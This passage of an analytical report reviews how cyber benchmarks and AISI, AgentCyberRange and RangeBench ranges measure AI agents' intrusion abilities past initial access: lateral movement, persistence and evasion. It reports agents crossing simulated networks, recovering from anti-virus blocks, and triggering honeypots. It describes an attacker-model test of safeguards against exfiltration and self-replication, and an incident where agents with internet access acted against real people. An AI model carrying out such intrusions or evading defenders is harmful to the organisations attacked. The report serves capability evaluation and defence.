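| AISI ranges* | – | P | P | R | P | – | P | P | None | No |
| CAIBench ranges | R | R | P | R | P | P | P | P | None | None described |
| AgentCyberRange | R | R | R | R | R | R | P | P | Initial access | In some networks |
| **Suites requiring the stage** | 10 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | | |
| **Suites scoring it separately** | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |

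Under the rule, ExploitGym gets an R for initial access because the secret string lies outside the area that the model has permission to read, so the model has to take control of something to reach it. The suite also covers one post-compromise stage, privilege escalation, even though it seems to be purely about exploits. Of its 869 tasks, 186 attack the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what each user and program may do. A model that takes over the kernel gains rights it did not start with. Each task has a single target and ends when the model reads the string, so the suite doesn't test lateral movement or persistence. Anthropic's card gives one total for all the targets, so it doesn't score privilege escalation separately.

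CyScenarioBench is harder to code because its tasks are private. Lateral movement gets an R because Irregular describes scenarios in which the model must work out which credentials open which machines. Credential access also gets an R because some scenarios require the model to extract login details from recordings of simulated meetings. Evasion is less clear. The networks contain monitoring tools that react to the attacker, and Irregular counts avoiding them as part of good lateral movement. Evasion gets a P because Irregular doesn't say whether a model that sets off alarms can still complete the scenario. If it can't, the code would be R, and the evasion count would rise from two to three.

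Seven of the thirteen suites are private, and their rows depend on how much their makers published. For example, AISI's summary of its ranges doesn't list the 32 steps of The Last Ones. With a full list, some P's in that row would probably become R's.

### Uneven coverage after the foothold

The suites have a coverage gap, but its size varies greatly between stages. Four suites now require lateral movement. Their public descriptions all came out after March 2025, when Rodriguez and colleagues published their criticism, so part of the gap they described has since closed.

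Persistence is still almost untested. Only one of AgentCyberRange's eight networks requires it. Some machines in that network restart during the task, and a model loses its access unless it has set up a way back in. Four of the eight require evasion, and all eight require lateral movement.

Separate scores for post-compromise stages are even rarer than tasks that test them. Evasion is the only such stage with a published score, and that score, from Google DeepMind, covers operational security more broadly. AgentCyberRange records whether a model gained ordinary or administrator-level control of each machine, but Liu and colleagues combine the two in a single success rate. They also sorted the models' actions into seven categories based on ATT&CK, none of which is persistence. The results show that the models spent most of their effort on reconnaissance and exploitation, but not how often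 they succeeded at each stage.

Counting suites also hides how few network tests there are. Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitGym, ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and CVE Rediscovery have more than 5,000 tasks between them, though some probably use the same vulnerabilities. AISI and AgentCyberRange together have ten networks. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since one network can take dozens of steps to cross. But with so few networks, a single badly designed one could distort the results for lateral movement, whereas a badly designed CyberGym task would make no visible difference to that suite's results.

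Even initial access, with its ten R's, has narrow coverage, because nearly all of these tasks involve exploiting a software flaw. Liu and colleagues say that AgentCyberRange leaves out phishing and other social engineering, and of the thirteen suites, only CyScenarioBench has a description that mentions employees to deceive. According to the Verizon report cited in CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), exploits were the most common way in but began only 31% of breaches. The group that broke into the building-supplies distributor didn't need to exploit a software flaw, so a model could help with that whole intrusion and still score zero on ExploitBench.

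Anthropic has tasks for command and control and data theft, despite the zeros for both, but it uses them to test its safeguards. In this test, one AI model plays an attacker and makes up to 400 calls to a safeguarded Claude model, trying to get help with a concrete goal. The goals include copying data out through various channels, communicating with a control server, ransomware and self-replication. An automatic check determines whether the attacker reached the goal.

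The results show how well the safeguards hold. For a public release with working safeguards, that may be more useful to know than what Claude could do without them. But some organisations get access to Mythos without Fable's safeguards, and a thief who copied the model would not face them either. The published results don't show how much the model could help these users with data theft.

### Why exploitation dominates

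Exploitation is easy to grade. A vulnerability either exists or it doesn't, as CrowdStrike notes, and the same is true of a working exploit. In ExploitBench, a program checks each step, so nobody has to read what the model did. The program reruns the exploit with the computer's memory arranged differently, which prevents a model from passing by hard-coding a lucky answer.

In ExploitGym, a model sometimes gets the secret string through a different flaw from the one it was given, so an AI judge checks which flaw the model used. In Anthropic's runs, the judge was the same model as the one being tested.

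Ease of grading also explains only part of why the suites test some stages and not others. Anthropic's safeguards test already checks automatically for data theft and command and control, and Liu and colleagues test persistence by restarting machines, so capability tests could grade these stages too. Evasion is harder to grade because a tester has to decide which security product to run, how attentive the simulated staff should be and how much suspicion counts as getting caught. A model that evades one product may fail against another, so a pass is harder to interpret than a working exploit.

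A better explanation for the rarity of network tests is that they take more work, time and computation to run. A task with one vulnerable program fits in a container that testers can delete and restart in moments, and they can run thousands side by side. A range needs many machines, with accounts, data and connections between them, and testers have to restore all of it after every attempt. Attempts also take longer. In Liu and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 28 minutes on each web application and 85 minutes on each network task. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text they read and write) for each task in its narrow suite, but allows up to 100 million on its ranges.

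This cost reduces the weight given to the later stages. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It based the estimate on the narrow suite alone, because two ranges were too few to work with, so the trend includes no attacks across a network. The gap is small, since AISI does test lateral movement and reports the range results alongside the trend as further evidence.

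Exploitation tasks are also almost ready-made. Developers publish details of flaws once they have fixed them, and Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which automatically searches open-source software for bugs, supplied the flaws used in CyberGym and some of those in ExploitGym. Nobody publishes working copies of company networks, including their forgotten accounts and badly configured servers. An incident report may describe such a network, but someone still has to build it. Six senior security experts helped build AgentCyberRange, and Irregular builds each scenario from scratch so that models cannot have seen it in training.

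Demand from defenders also encourages tests of exploitation. Software makers want AI that finds flaws, so these tests measure a useful capability as well as a dangerous one. According to Pogorelec, a Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous version's discovery results when scanning Firefox. Far fewer legitimate customers need a model that can stay hidden in a network. CrowdStrike complains more generally that benchmarks tend to reflect their creators' research priorities instead of the work that security teams do. It sells software that detects intruders, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the later stages, but its complaint fits what happened after CyberGym became too easy, when Anthropic replaced it in its card with a harder test of the same kind of skill.

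### The case for keeping the emphasis

The concentration on exploitation would matter less if exploitation were also the main skill needed inside a network, and it is probably an important one. ATT&CK lists the exploitation of software flaws under several tactics, including initial access, privilege escalation and lateral movement. An intruder who can write exploits may use that skill to get into the first machine, gain administrator rights and move to the next server.

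In an intrusion where every step has to succeed, this repetition makes skill at exploitation more valuable. Suppose a route requires three exploits and one stolen password, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole attack works about 6% of the time. AI that raised the chance for each exploit to 80% would raise the overall rate to 26%, roughly four times as high. The same improvement in stealing passwords would raise it only to 10%. On such a route, a tester who could measure only one skill should measure exploitation.

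The answer is the opposite for a route with one exploit and three stolen passwords, so the argument depends on how intruders usually move once they are inside. Liu and colleagues describe an attack in AgentCyberRange that used both exploits and a stolen password. GPT-5.5 exploited flaws on three machines in succession. The flaw on the second machine could be exploited only by someone who had logged in, and the model could log in because it had found an administrator's password on the first. Exploitation helped at every machine, but a test of exploitation alone would not have covered the step that connected the first two.

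Exploiting a program in a container also differs from exploiting it on a monitored server, where an intruder may get only one attempt before someone investigates. Anthropic, by contrast, gives a model five attempts at each Firefox task. High scores on exploitation suites are therefore good evidence about one part of lateral movement and privilege escalation, but much weaker evidence about persistence, which means keeping access after getting in.

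### What a map of stages leaves out

An R doesn't show how difficult a stage is. The persistence requirement in AgentCyberRange may be easy for a model that knows the machines will restart, or very hard for one that doesn't. The map also doesn't show how much a stage matters to real attackers. The zero for data theft would be unimportant if copying files out were the easy part of most intrusions, but serious if most intruders were caught at that stage.

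The largest omission is orchestration, the work of choosing, ordering and connecting the steps of an attack. ATT&CK lists behaviours separately, and Guru and colleagues at Anthropic found no entry in it for an AI agent that links them. A map built on ATT&CK's tactics also leaves orchestration out. A suite that tests eight stages in eight unrelated tasks would have the same row in the map as one that tests them in a single campaign.

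The two suites could give very different results for the same model. A model that succeeds at 95% of separate steps looks almost perfect on a list of tasks, but if it had to complete 32 such steps in a row without retrying any, it would finish only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. A small improvement on a task suite can therefore greatly increase the chance of completing a campaign. In real campaigns, a model can often retry a failed step or find another route, but knowing when to do so is part of orchestration.

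Irregular designed CyScenarioBench around this skill. Irregular says models often do well on individual tasks, then fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. They lose track of what they have already changed, choose the wrong branch or follow a plan into a dead end. When the company introduced its scenario tests, recent models had solved most of its older tasks, including ones rated hard, but no model it had tested had solved any scenario. At that time, task scores overstated how well a model could run an intrusion alone.

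## How AI agents perform after gaining a foothold

Newer models do much better on CyScenarioBench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time on average, and the later GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular keeps its scenarios private, so most public evidence on how agents behave inside a network comes from AISI's ranges and two academic benchmarks, AgentCyberRange and RangeBench.

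The strongest models can now cross a simulated company network without help, but it is much less clear whether the later stages are harder for them than getting in. Neither AgentCyberRange's headline figure nor RangeBench's shows which is harder, though the first makes the later stages look easier and the second makes them look harder.

### AISI's first two ranges

AISI began with adapted versions of public CTF challenges. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute later built its own networks because CTF tasks were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. Rodriguez and colleagues made a similar criticism a month later.

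The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its 32 steps end in full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

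These averages suggest that a few hard steps, mostly past the early part of the chain, caused most of the failures, though ten runs are too few to be sure. The ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of those, so the seven failed runs completed about 18 steps on average. If every step had carried the same risk of ending the run, a 30% completion rate would imply 96.3% success per step, and the failed runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average.

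AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. That is twice the April version's completion rate, but if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out this far ahead about 18% of the time. The second range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence of progress. It simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer version finished it in three of ten attempts, and the April version never did. The April version got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

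OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as the April version. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported the model's first result on The Last Ones as two out of ten, and AISI's May post gives three out of ten.

In July, AISI compared these closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. On AISI's narrow tasks, which test separate skills such as exploitation, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6. On The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 only up to step 11, then stalled, and overall got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for one step or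 loses track of a long plan. Still, an evaluator using only the narrow tasks would have overestimated how well both models perform in a network.

### Zero Energy

AISI has since built harder ranges, and OpenAI's newest models solved the hardest one in their first tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones. The builders also planted no route through it, so a model has to find weaknesses that they overlooked.

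Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

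| Range | Model | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

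The total for GPT-6 Astra covers only the runs that ran to completion. Twelve successes in twelve attempts rule out a true success rate below about 78%, at the usual 5% level. That rate applies only to this network and these test conditions, which favoured the model. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave it a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The error made the range easier than its designers intended, but not unrealistic, since real networks contain set-up errors too.

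OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, the most dangerous level in its own safety rules, and AISI said its results support that rating. In this case, at least, a test of a whole intrusion counted toward the assessment of a model. AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for any other developer's models.

### How much depends on the budget

A range result also depends on how long the testers let a model work. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and its median run 15.4 hours. It would have scored zero out of twelve under the two-hour limit that Liu and colleagues set for AgentCyberRange.

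AISI limits runs by tokens instead, with a cap of 100 million on The Last Ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined how five models' progress on that range grew with the number of tokens used. Three were still improving at the cap. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint at a high score short of the maximum.

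McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the last doubling of the budget, from 50 to 100 million tokens, and called growth weak if it was less than one percentage point per tenfold increase. This is a low bar for "still improving", because on a 32-step range with five runs per model, one extra step in one run is enough to clear it. So the result doesn't show that the three models still improving would have finished with more tokens. It is stronger evidence about the two that levelled off, since by this measure neither gained a step in any run during the last doubling. The newer Mythos Preview's remaining failures therefore look like real limits under that set-up rather than the effect of a tight budget.

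A small budget skews the comparison between stages because it hurts long tasks more than short ones. If a model needed two hours to get into a network and ten more to cross it, testers who stopped it after three would see it succeed at initial access and fail at the rest. AISI's posts also suggest that low budgets increasingly understate what new models can do, since recent models benefit most from extra tokens. An attacker's budget may be at least as large as a tester's. A full 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

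### AgentCyberRange

AgentCyberRange, from June 2026, shows in much more detail how agents fail. It includes eight company networks with a total of 156 machines. Liu and colleagues gave each AI system the address of an entry point and a limit of 500 steps and two hours, and scored it by the share of target machines it took over. In a separate set of tasks, the systems had to find and exploit as many of the 110 flaws in 15 web applications as they could, with a limit of 150 steps per application. Every system had three attempts at each task.

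| Model | Target machines taken over, average | Taken over in at least one of three attempts | Web flaws exploited, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 43.9% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 22.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13.0% | 19.5% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.2% | 19.5% | 8.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 19.5% | 8.2% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 5.7% | 12.2% | 3.0% |

The network percentages are consistent with a total of 41 scored machines, two fewer than the 43 on attack paths. GPT-5.5 therefore took over about 13 machines per attempt across the eight networks. The figures for Opus 4.7 exclude 12 runs in which it refused to continue on safety grounds.

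GPT-5.5's score on the network tasks, which Liu and colleagues call "post-exploitation", is almost twice its score on web exploitation. The two scores count different things, so the gap doesn't show that models find the later stages easier. A web score of 100% would mean exploiting every known flaw in every application, whereas an intruder usually needs only one. Across its three attempts, GPT-5.5 exploited 31 of the 110 flaws, or 28%. Those flaws were spread over 12 of the 15 applications, so counting applications with at least one exploited flaw would give a score of 80%. That change of unit alone would reverse the ranking of the two stages, although the 80% overstates initial access because some of the flaws don't give control of a machine.

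The network score also includes some initial access, because an agent has to break into an entry machine before it can reach the others. If each of the eight networks has one entry machine among the 41 machines, an agent that took over all the entry machines and no others would score 19.5%, which is higher than the average of every system in the table except GPT-5.5. The published scores for the other five systems therefore don't rule out that most of their success came from initial access.

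Agents also get more than three times as many steps on network tasks as on web tasks, and nobody knows what GPT-5.5 would have scored on the web applications with 500 steps. Even on the network tasks, the 120-minute limit probably kept slower systems from some successes, because GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes.

### Where the agents went wrong

Liu and colleagues' account of the agents' failures is more useful than the scores for judging the later stages of an intrusion. The agents chose targets badly and spent much of their effort on machines with no exploitable weakness. An experienced human tester would rank machines by what they expose and what compromising them is likely to lead to.

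The agents also missed information they could already access. In one network, the intended route ran through a company wiki. An agent that controlled the wiki could have searched it for passwords, used one to reach the company's source code, and found a flaw there that led to the next machine. The agents took over the wiki but didn't search it systematically, so they didn't find the rest of the route. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for penetration testing (authorised break-ins that check a company's security), also failed to find it.

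In this failure, the agents had already completed the exploitation. They lacked something like an investigator's habit of going through the files, rather than skill at exploitation. A suite made up only of exploitation tasks wouldn't reveal this weakness or show when a newer model had overcome it.

Hints helped only when they were specific. A map of the network made little difference to several AI systems. When Liu and colleagues also named the weaknesses to look for, GPT-5.5's score rose from 31.7% to 46.3%, though it still left more than half of the target machines uncompromised.

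The results also varied between attempts. In one, GPT-5.5 tried a ready-made exploit against a service and failed. In another, it wrote its own and took over the machine. A benchmark may count this as unreliability, but an intruder who can make several attempts gets the better result. The figure for at least one success in three attempts, 43.9%, may therefore be more relevant, provided that the failed attempts don't alert anyone. Some of the networks have defences, and the agents were noisy on those networks.

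The networks leave out cloud accounts and attacks on Windows domains, the central systems that manage accounts and permissions in many companies. These omissions matter a great deal for lateral movement because an intruder who gains control of a domain or a cloud account can often reach other machines by logging in.

### RangeBench: the same attack at three depths

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to build test networks, to get round the shortage of them. The agents start from separate, published software flaws, work out which ones could follow each other in an attack, and build networks that contain them. The resulting benchmark, RangeBench, was released in August 2026 and contains 1,148 networks based on 287 attack paths, each in four sizes.

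Every network has three layers with one vulnerable machine in each. The agent can reach the second layer only from a foothold in the first, and the third only from the second. Each vulnerable machine holds a hidden objective, so a single run shows how many machines deep the agent got. Each run gets 300 turns and one hour. This design compares stages better than two separate sets of tasks would, because the entry machine, the model and the budget are the same at every depth.

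In the main test, the agents were told the layout of the network, the target services, the flaw in each service and any login details they needed, but they had no ready-made exploits. Between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that took over the entry machine failed to complete the path, which Jiang and colleagues call a substantial gap between early and sustained compromise.

They publish the two-machine rate only for Kimi K3, but the other models' rates can be calculated from their average progress scores. Each score is the mean of the success rates at the three depths, so the missing rate for GLM-5.2 is 3 × 51.2 − 62.8 − 41.2 = 49.6%. The last two columns show each rate divided by the one before it.

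| Model | First machine | First two | All three | Second, once past the first | Third, once past the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 64.2% | 55.7% | 87% | 87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 49.6% | 41.2% | 79% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57.8% | 44.6% | 36.2% | 77% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 30.9% | 23.5% | 70% | 76% |

Once past the first machine, all four models succeeded more often at each later machine than they had at the first. The gap that Jiang and colleagues report is real, but it comes from having to succeed two more times, so it doesn't show that moving deeper is harder than getting in.

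The success rates also don't show that moving deeper is easier, because Jiang and colleagues count refusals and early exits as failures. A model that refuses will often do so at the start, which lowers the rate for the first machine. This may partly explain GPT-5.6 Luna's low score, since its runs were much shorter than the other models'. The runs that get past the first machine are therefore a favourable sample, which raises the rates for later machines. The time limit lowers those rates, because an agent that reaches the third machine has already used part of its hour.

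The one-hour limit probably mattered most in the largest networks. Every model's success rate fell by roughly ten percentage points from the smallest networks (about seven visible machines) to the largest (about 50), while its time per run rose by 71% to 84%. In the largest networks, the median run took 60 minutes for GLM-5.2 and almost 64 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. About half of these runs must have used the full hour, so some of the failures may be unfinished attempts.

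Removing information had a far larger effect than adding machines. Kimi K3 completed 55.7% of the paths with full information, 20.1% with only the network layout and the objective, and 15.4% with only the entry address and the objective. The other three models showed the same pattern. As in AgentCyberRange, a map of the network alone helped little.

In a larger collection of runs, Kimi K3 took over the first machine 74% of the time when given full information, and completed the path in 76% of those runs. When given only the entry address and the objective, it took over the first machine 46% of the time and completed the path in 33% of those runs. Completing the path means taking over two more machines, so these completion rates are equivalent to success rates of about 87% and 57% per machine. That is a drop of about a third per machine, similar to the drop for the first machine. The completion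 rate fell more sharply because the drop compounds over two machines.

Jiang and colleagues also kept only the 62% of candidate networks that an AI agent could complete when given written attack instructions. The success rates would therefore probably be lower on a random selection of networks.

### Exploits and passwords as ways to move

Under the coding rule for the map of suites, RangeBench would get an R for lateral movement, but it tests only a narrow form of it. Each move is another attack on a published flaw, so the agent in effect repeats initial access from a new position. Jiang and colleagues describe the paths as linear and centred on such flaws.

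Intruders often move with valid credentials instead, as the group at the building-supplies distributor did. The group had to find the administrator's password, work out which machines it opened, and choose one worth opening, all of which was harder than using the password. RangeBench tests very little of this work because in the main test the agent already has any login details it needs.

It is unclear whether this makes RangeBench too easy or too hard as a test of lateral movement. Logging in takes much less skill than exploiting a flaw, so a model that fails at the second machine in RangeBench might have got in with a stolen password. But an agent that ignores the passwords in a company wiki would do worse on a path that depended on them. Jiang and colleagues' results with less information suggest that agents search poorly, but those agents were looking for flaws more than for passwords.

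AgentCyberRange tests this kind of work more directly, but Liu and colleagues list credential reuse as a technique for only one of its eight networks. Lateral movement that depends on passwords and permissions therefore remains poorly covered, even in tests that require moving between machines.

### From autonomous success to uplift

These ranges now test much of the lateral movement that earlier evaluations missed, but their results have not shown that exploitation tests undercounted what models can do alone. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real systems and on whole attack scenarios. Success rose from 17% to 39% on the hard flaw-finding tasks and from 27% to 59% on the scenarios. Both rates slightly more than doubled, so an evaluator who ran only the flaw-finding tasks would also have seen the improvement. In AISI's comparison of open-weight models,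 GLM-5.2 looked stronger on the narrow tasks than on the range.

Results on the Zero Energy range are the best evidence that network tests add information that exploitation scores miss. The same change of model raised success there from zero to 11 out of 11, a jump that small gains at each step can produce in a long attack. An exploitation score would have shown that GPT-6 Astra was better, but not that it could now complete an entire attack of this kind.

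RangeBench does not test persistence, meaning how well an agent can keep its access over a period such as three weeks. Each run lasts an hour, and nothing in the published design takes away the agent's foothold.

None of these tests measures uplift, because none includes people who attempt the same network without AI. The 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones assumes that a human expert could complete it. Even a model that finished every time might not increase such an expert's chance of success, but it would add speed and scale. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, about the cost of 40 minutes of a specialist's time at the $500,000 salary in Google DeepMind's survey.

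An agent's success rate sets a minimum for a beginner who uses it, so the minimum depends on which agent the beginner can get. AISI switched off the safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do. A beginner can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, but GLM-5.2, the strongest one AISI had tested by July 2026, stalled well before the end of The Last Ones. On that range, the minimum was close to zero for a beginner using GLM-5.2 and about 60% for somebody with unrestricted access to the newer Mythos Preview.

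Autonomous scores can also understate uplift, because a human intruder may supply what the agent lacks. In RangeBench, giving Kimi K3 details of the services, flaws and credentials raised its success rate from about 20% to 56%. A person who had already found some of those details might do far better with the model than the model does alone. The uplift would depend on how far the same person would have got without the model.

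## Tests of evasion and persistence with defences running

Most of the agents in these ranges worked with no defenders watching. Tests with defences running are newer and less common. They suggest that strong models can often get past automated security software but leave many signs that an attentive security team could notice. The most direct evidence comes from Irregular, which found almost no improvement in evasion between two OpenAI models whose results differed greatly in its other tests. There is very little evidence about persistence.

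### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs defences tuned as a real organisation would tune them. Software that raises an alarm at anything unusual would catch nearly every intruder, but in a working company it would also flag many innocent logins, and staff would soon turn it down or stop reading the alerts. A range with no ordinary users produces few of these false alarms, because almost all the activity comes from the attacker, and this makes the defenders' job too easy. The test becomes too easy for the attacker if the software runs but nobody reads its alerts.

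A test also has to make alarms count against the attacker. In a real network, an alert may lead someone to disconnect the machine, and the intruder loses the foothold. If a test counts only the machines taken over, an agent that sets off fifty alarms scores the same as one that takes over as many machines without setting off any.

Persistence matters only over time, and a spy may want to stay in a network for months. Testers can simulate some of this in an afternoon by restarting machines on a schedule, but they can't reproduce the chance that somebody notices the intruder during those months.

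Finally, evaluators need two baselines to interpret the results. Running the same attack with the defences off shows how much the defences hinder the attacker. Having skilled people attack the same defended network shows whether the model's record is good, since people often go unnoticed too. CISA (2024) described an exercise in which its red team, a group of authorised attackers, took full control of a US federal organisation's Windows network. The organisation's defenders did not detect the team during the first phase, so an AI agent that also got through that phase unnoticed would only have matched the human team.

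### Four possible measures

Evaluators could score stealth and persistence in several ways, and each can mislead.

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per completed step | Alerts raised ÷ attack steps finished | One serious alert may matter more than twenty minor ones |
| Time to detection | Hours from the foothold until defenders recognise an intrusion | Many runs end before anyone notices |
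| Share of runs finished unnoticed | Runs that reach the goal undetected ÷ all runs | A few runs say little about the true rate |
| Access kept | Machines still controlled after a restart or clean-up ÷ machines controlled before | Breaking in again can look like staying in |

Suppose defenders catch five of twenty runs, after an hour on average, and the other fifteen reach a two-hour limit undetected. Reporting an average detection time of one hour would badly understate how long the intruders evaded detection, because three-quarters of them lasted at least twice that long. The share of runs still undetected after each hour is a better measure.

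The share of runs that finish unnoticed is the measure closest to what an attacker cares about, but it takes many runs to estimate well. Even if all ten runs in a test finish unnoticed, the true risk of detection per run could be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence.

To test whether an agent kept its access after a restart, testers should fix the original weakness before they check. Otherwise, an agent that lost its access in the restart could break in again the same way and get credit for persistence.

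### AISI's ranges in spring 2026 and after

In his February 2025 talk, Ghanem said that AISI was building defensive tools into its own networks. Fourteen months later, when AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, it wrote that its ranges still lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and did not penalise models for actions that would trigger alerts. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. It planned ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. In its July comparison of open-weight models, AISI listed the same features as missing.

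Realistic tests also carry risks. AISI gave agents internet access in one cyber evaluation, to match what an attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents used it to act against real people. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of its tests.

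Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved in every completed run, includes some of what AISI had planned. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the range had automated endpoint protection, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. But no security team monitored it, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because they worked badly on the range's virtual machines.

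Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that these models can defeat a hardened network with unattended security software. It is much weaker evidence that they can defeat a staffed one, because the attacks took so long. Constantin gives a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The risk of detection compounds with each hour, as it does with each step. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder in any given hour (an invented figure), the chance of finishing unnoticed would be about 45% for an attack of 15.4 hours and 11% for one of 42.6 hours. The faster model would then succeed about four times as often, although both have perfect scores on Zero Energy.

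### Irregular's evasion challenges

Irregular scores evasion separately. Its evasion challenges are among the short, self-contained tests, called atomic challenges, that it ran on GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

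Evasion is the weak point in these challenges, but in Google DeepMind's early-2025 tests, also built by Irregular, operational security was the model's best group of tasks, at 40%. The two sets of tasks differ, so the scores are not directly comparable.

GPT-6 Astra seems to evade some defences fairly reliably and others not at all, so its 52% average doesn't mean it has an even chance against any security product. According to Irregular, the model solved 20 of the 22 atomic challenges at least once. Since it averaged 100% in the other two groups, the two challenges it never solved must both be evasion challenges. With two zeros, an average of 52% is possible only if there are at least five evasion challenges. If there are five, the model succeeded 87% of the time on the other three, and if there are eight, 69% of the time on the other six.

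There are so few challenges that one breakthrough could raise the score a lot, and the lack of change between two models may not last. But for now, these results count against a simple version of the undercounting claim. An evaluator who looked only at exploitation would have seen a clear improvement and might have overstated the newer model's progress by assuming that evasion had also improved.

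The flat score is harder to reconcile with the result on Zero Energy, where endpoint protection was running and the same change of model raised the success rate from zero to 100%. Perhaps GPT-5.6 Sol failed there mainly because it couldn't find a route, rather than because the protection stopped it. If so, Zero Energy mostly tested research and planning despite its defences, and a high score on a defended range doesn't by itself show skill at evasion.

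### AgentCyberRange's defended networks

AgentCyberRange gives a closer view of how agents behave against active defences. Four of its eight networks involve defence evasion. Some run anti-virus software that blocks common attack code, and one has a program that quarantines suspicious files, monitors outgoing connections and shuts down malicious activity. In selected networks, an AI agent acts as a defender and responds to signs of attack, such as repeated failed logins. There are also honeypots, which are decoy services that legitimate users have no reason to use.

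The agents were better at recovering from blocks than at avoiding detection. Liu and colleagues found that when anti-virus software removed an agent's code, the agent could often adapt and quickly regain its foothold. They conclude that simple blocking based on known patterns is often not enough against AI agents. But the agents set off honeypots repeatedly, and left warnings in the logs that could have exposed the attack in a real company.

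One likely reason for the difference is feedback. An agent can detect that its code has disappeared and try again, but it may see nothing unusual when it touches a honeypot, because the alarm goes to the defenders. Agents would therefore do better in a test with only automatic blocking than in one that also has silent alarms.

Liu and colleagues describe this behaviour but don't report the number of alerts per step or the share of runs in which a defender would have caught the agent, so readers can't use their results to compare models for stealth.

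In the one network that requires persistence, restarts are a sensible test of one part of it, but the two-hour limit leaves out slower parts, such as keeping access after a password change a week later or a clean-up by staff who know about the intrusion. A low score in that network could also mean either that the agent lost its access or that it never got far enough for a restart to matter.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

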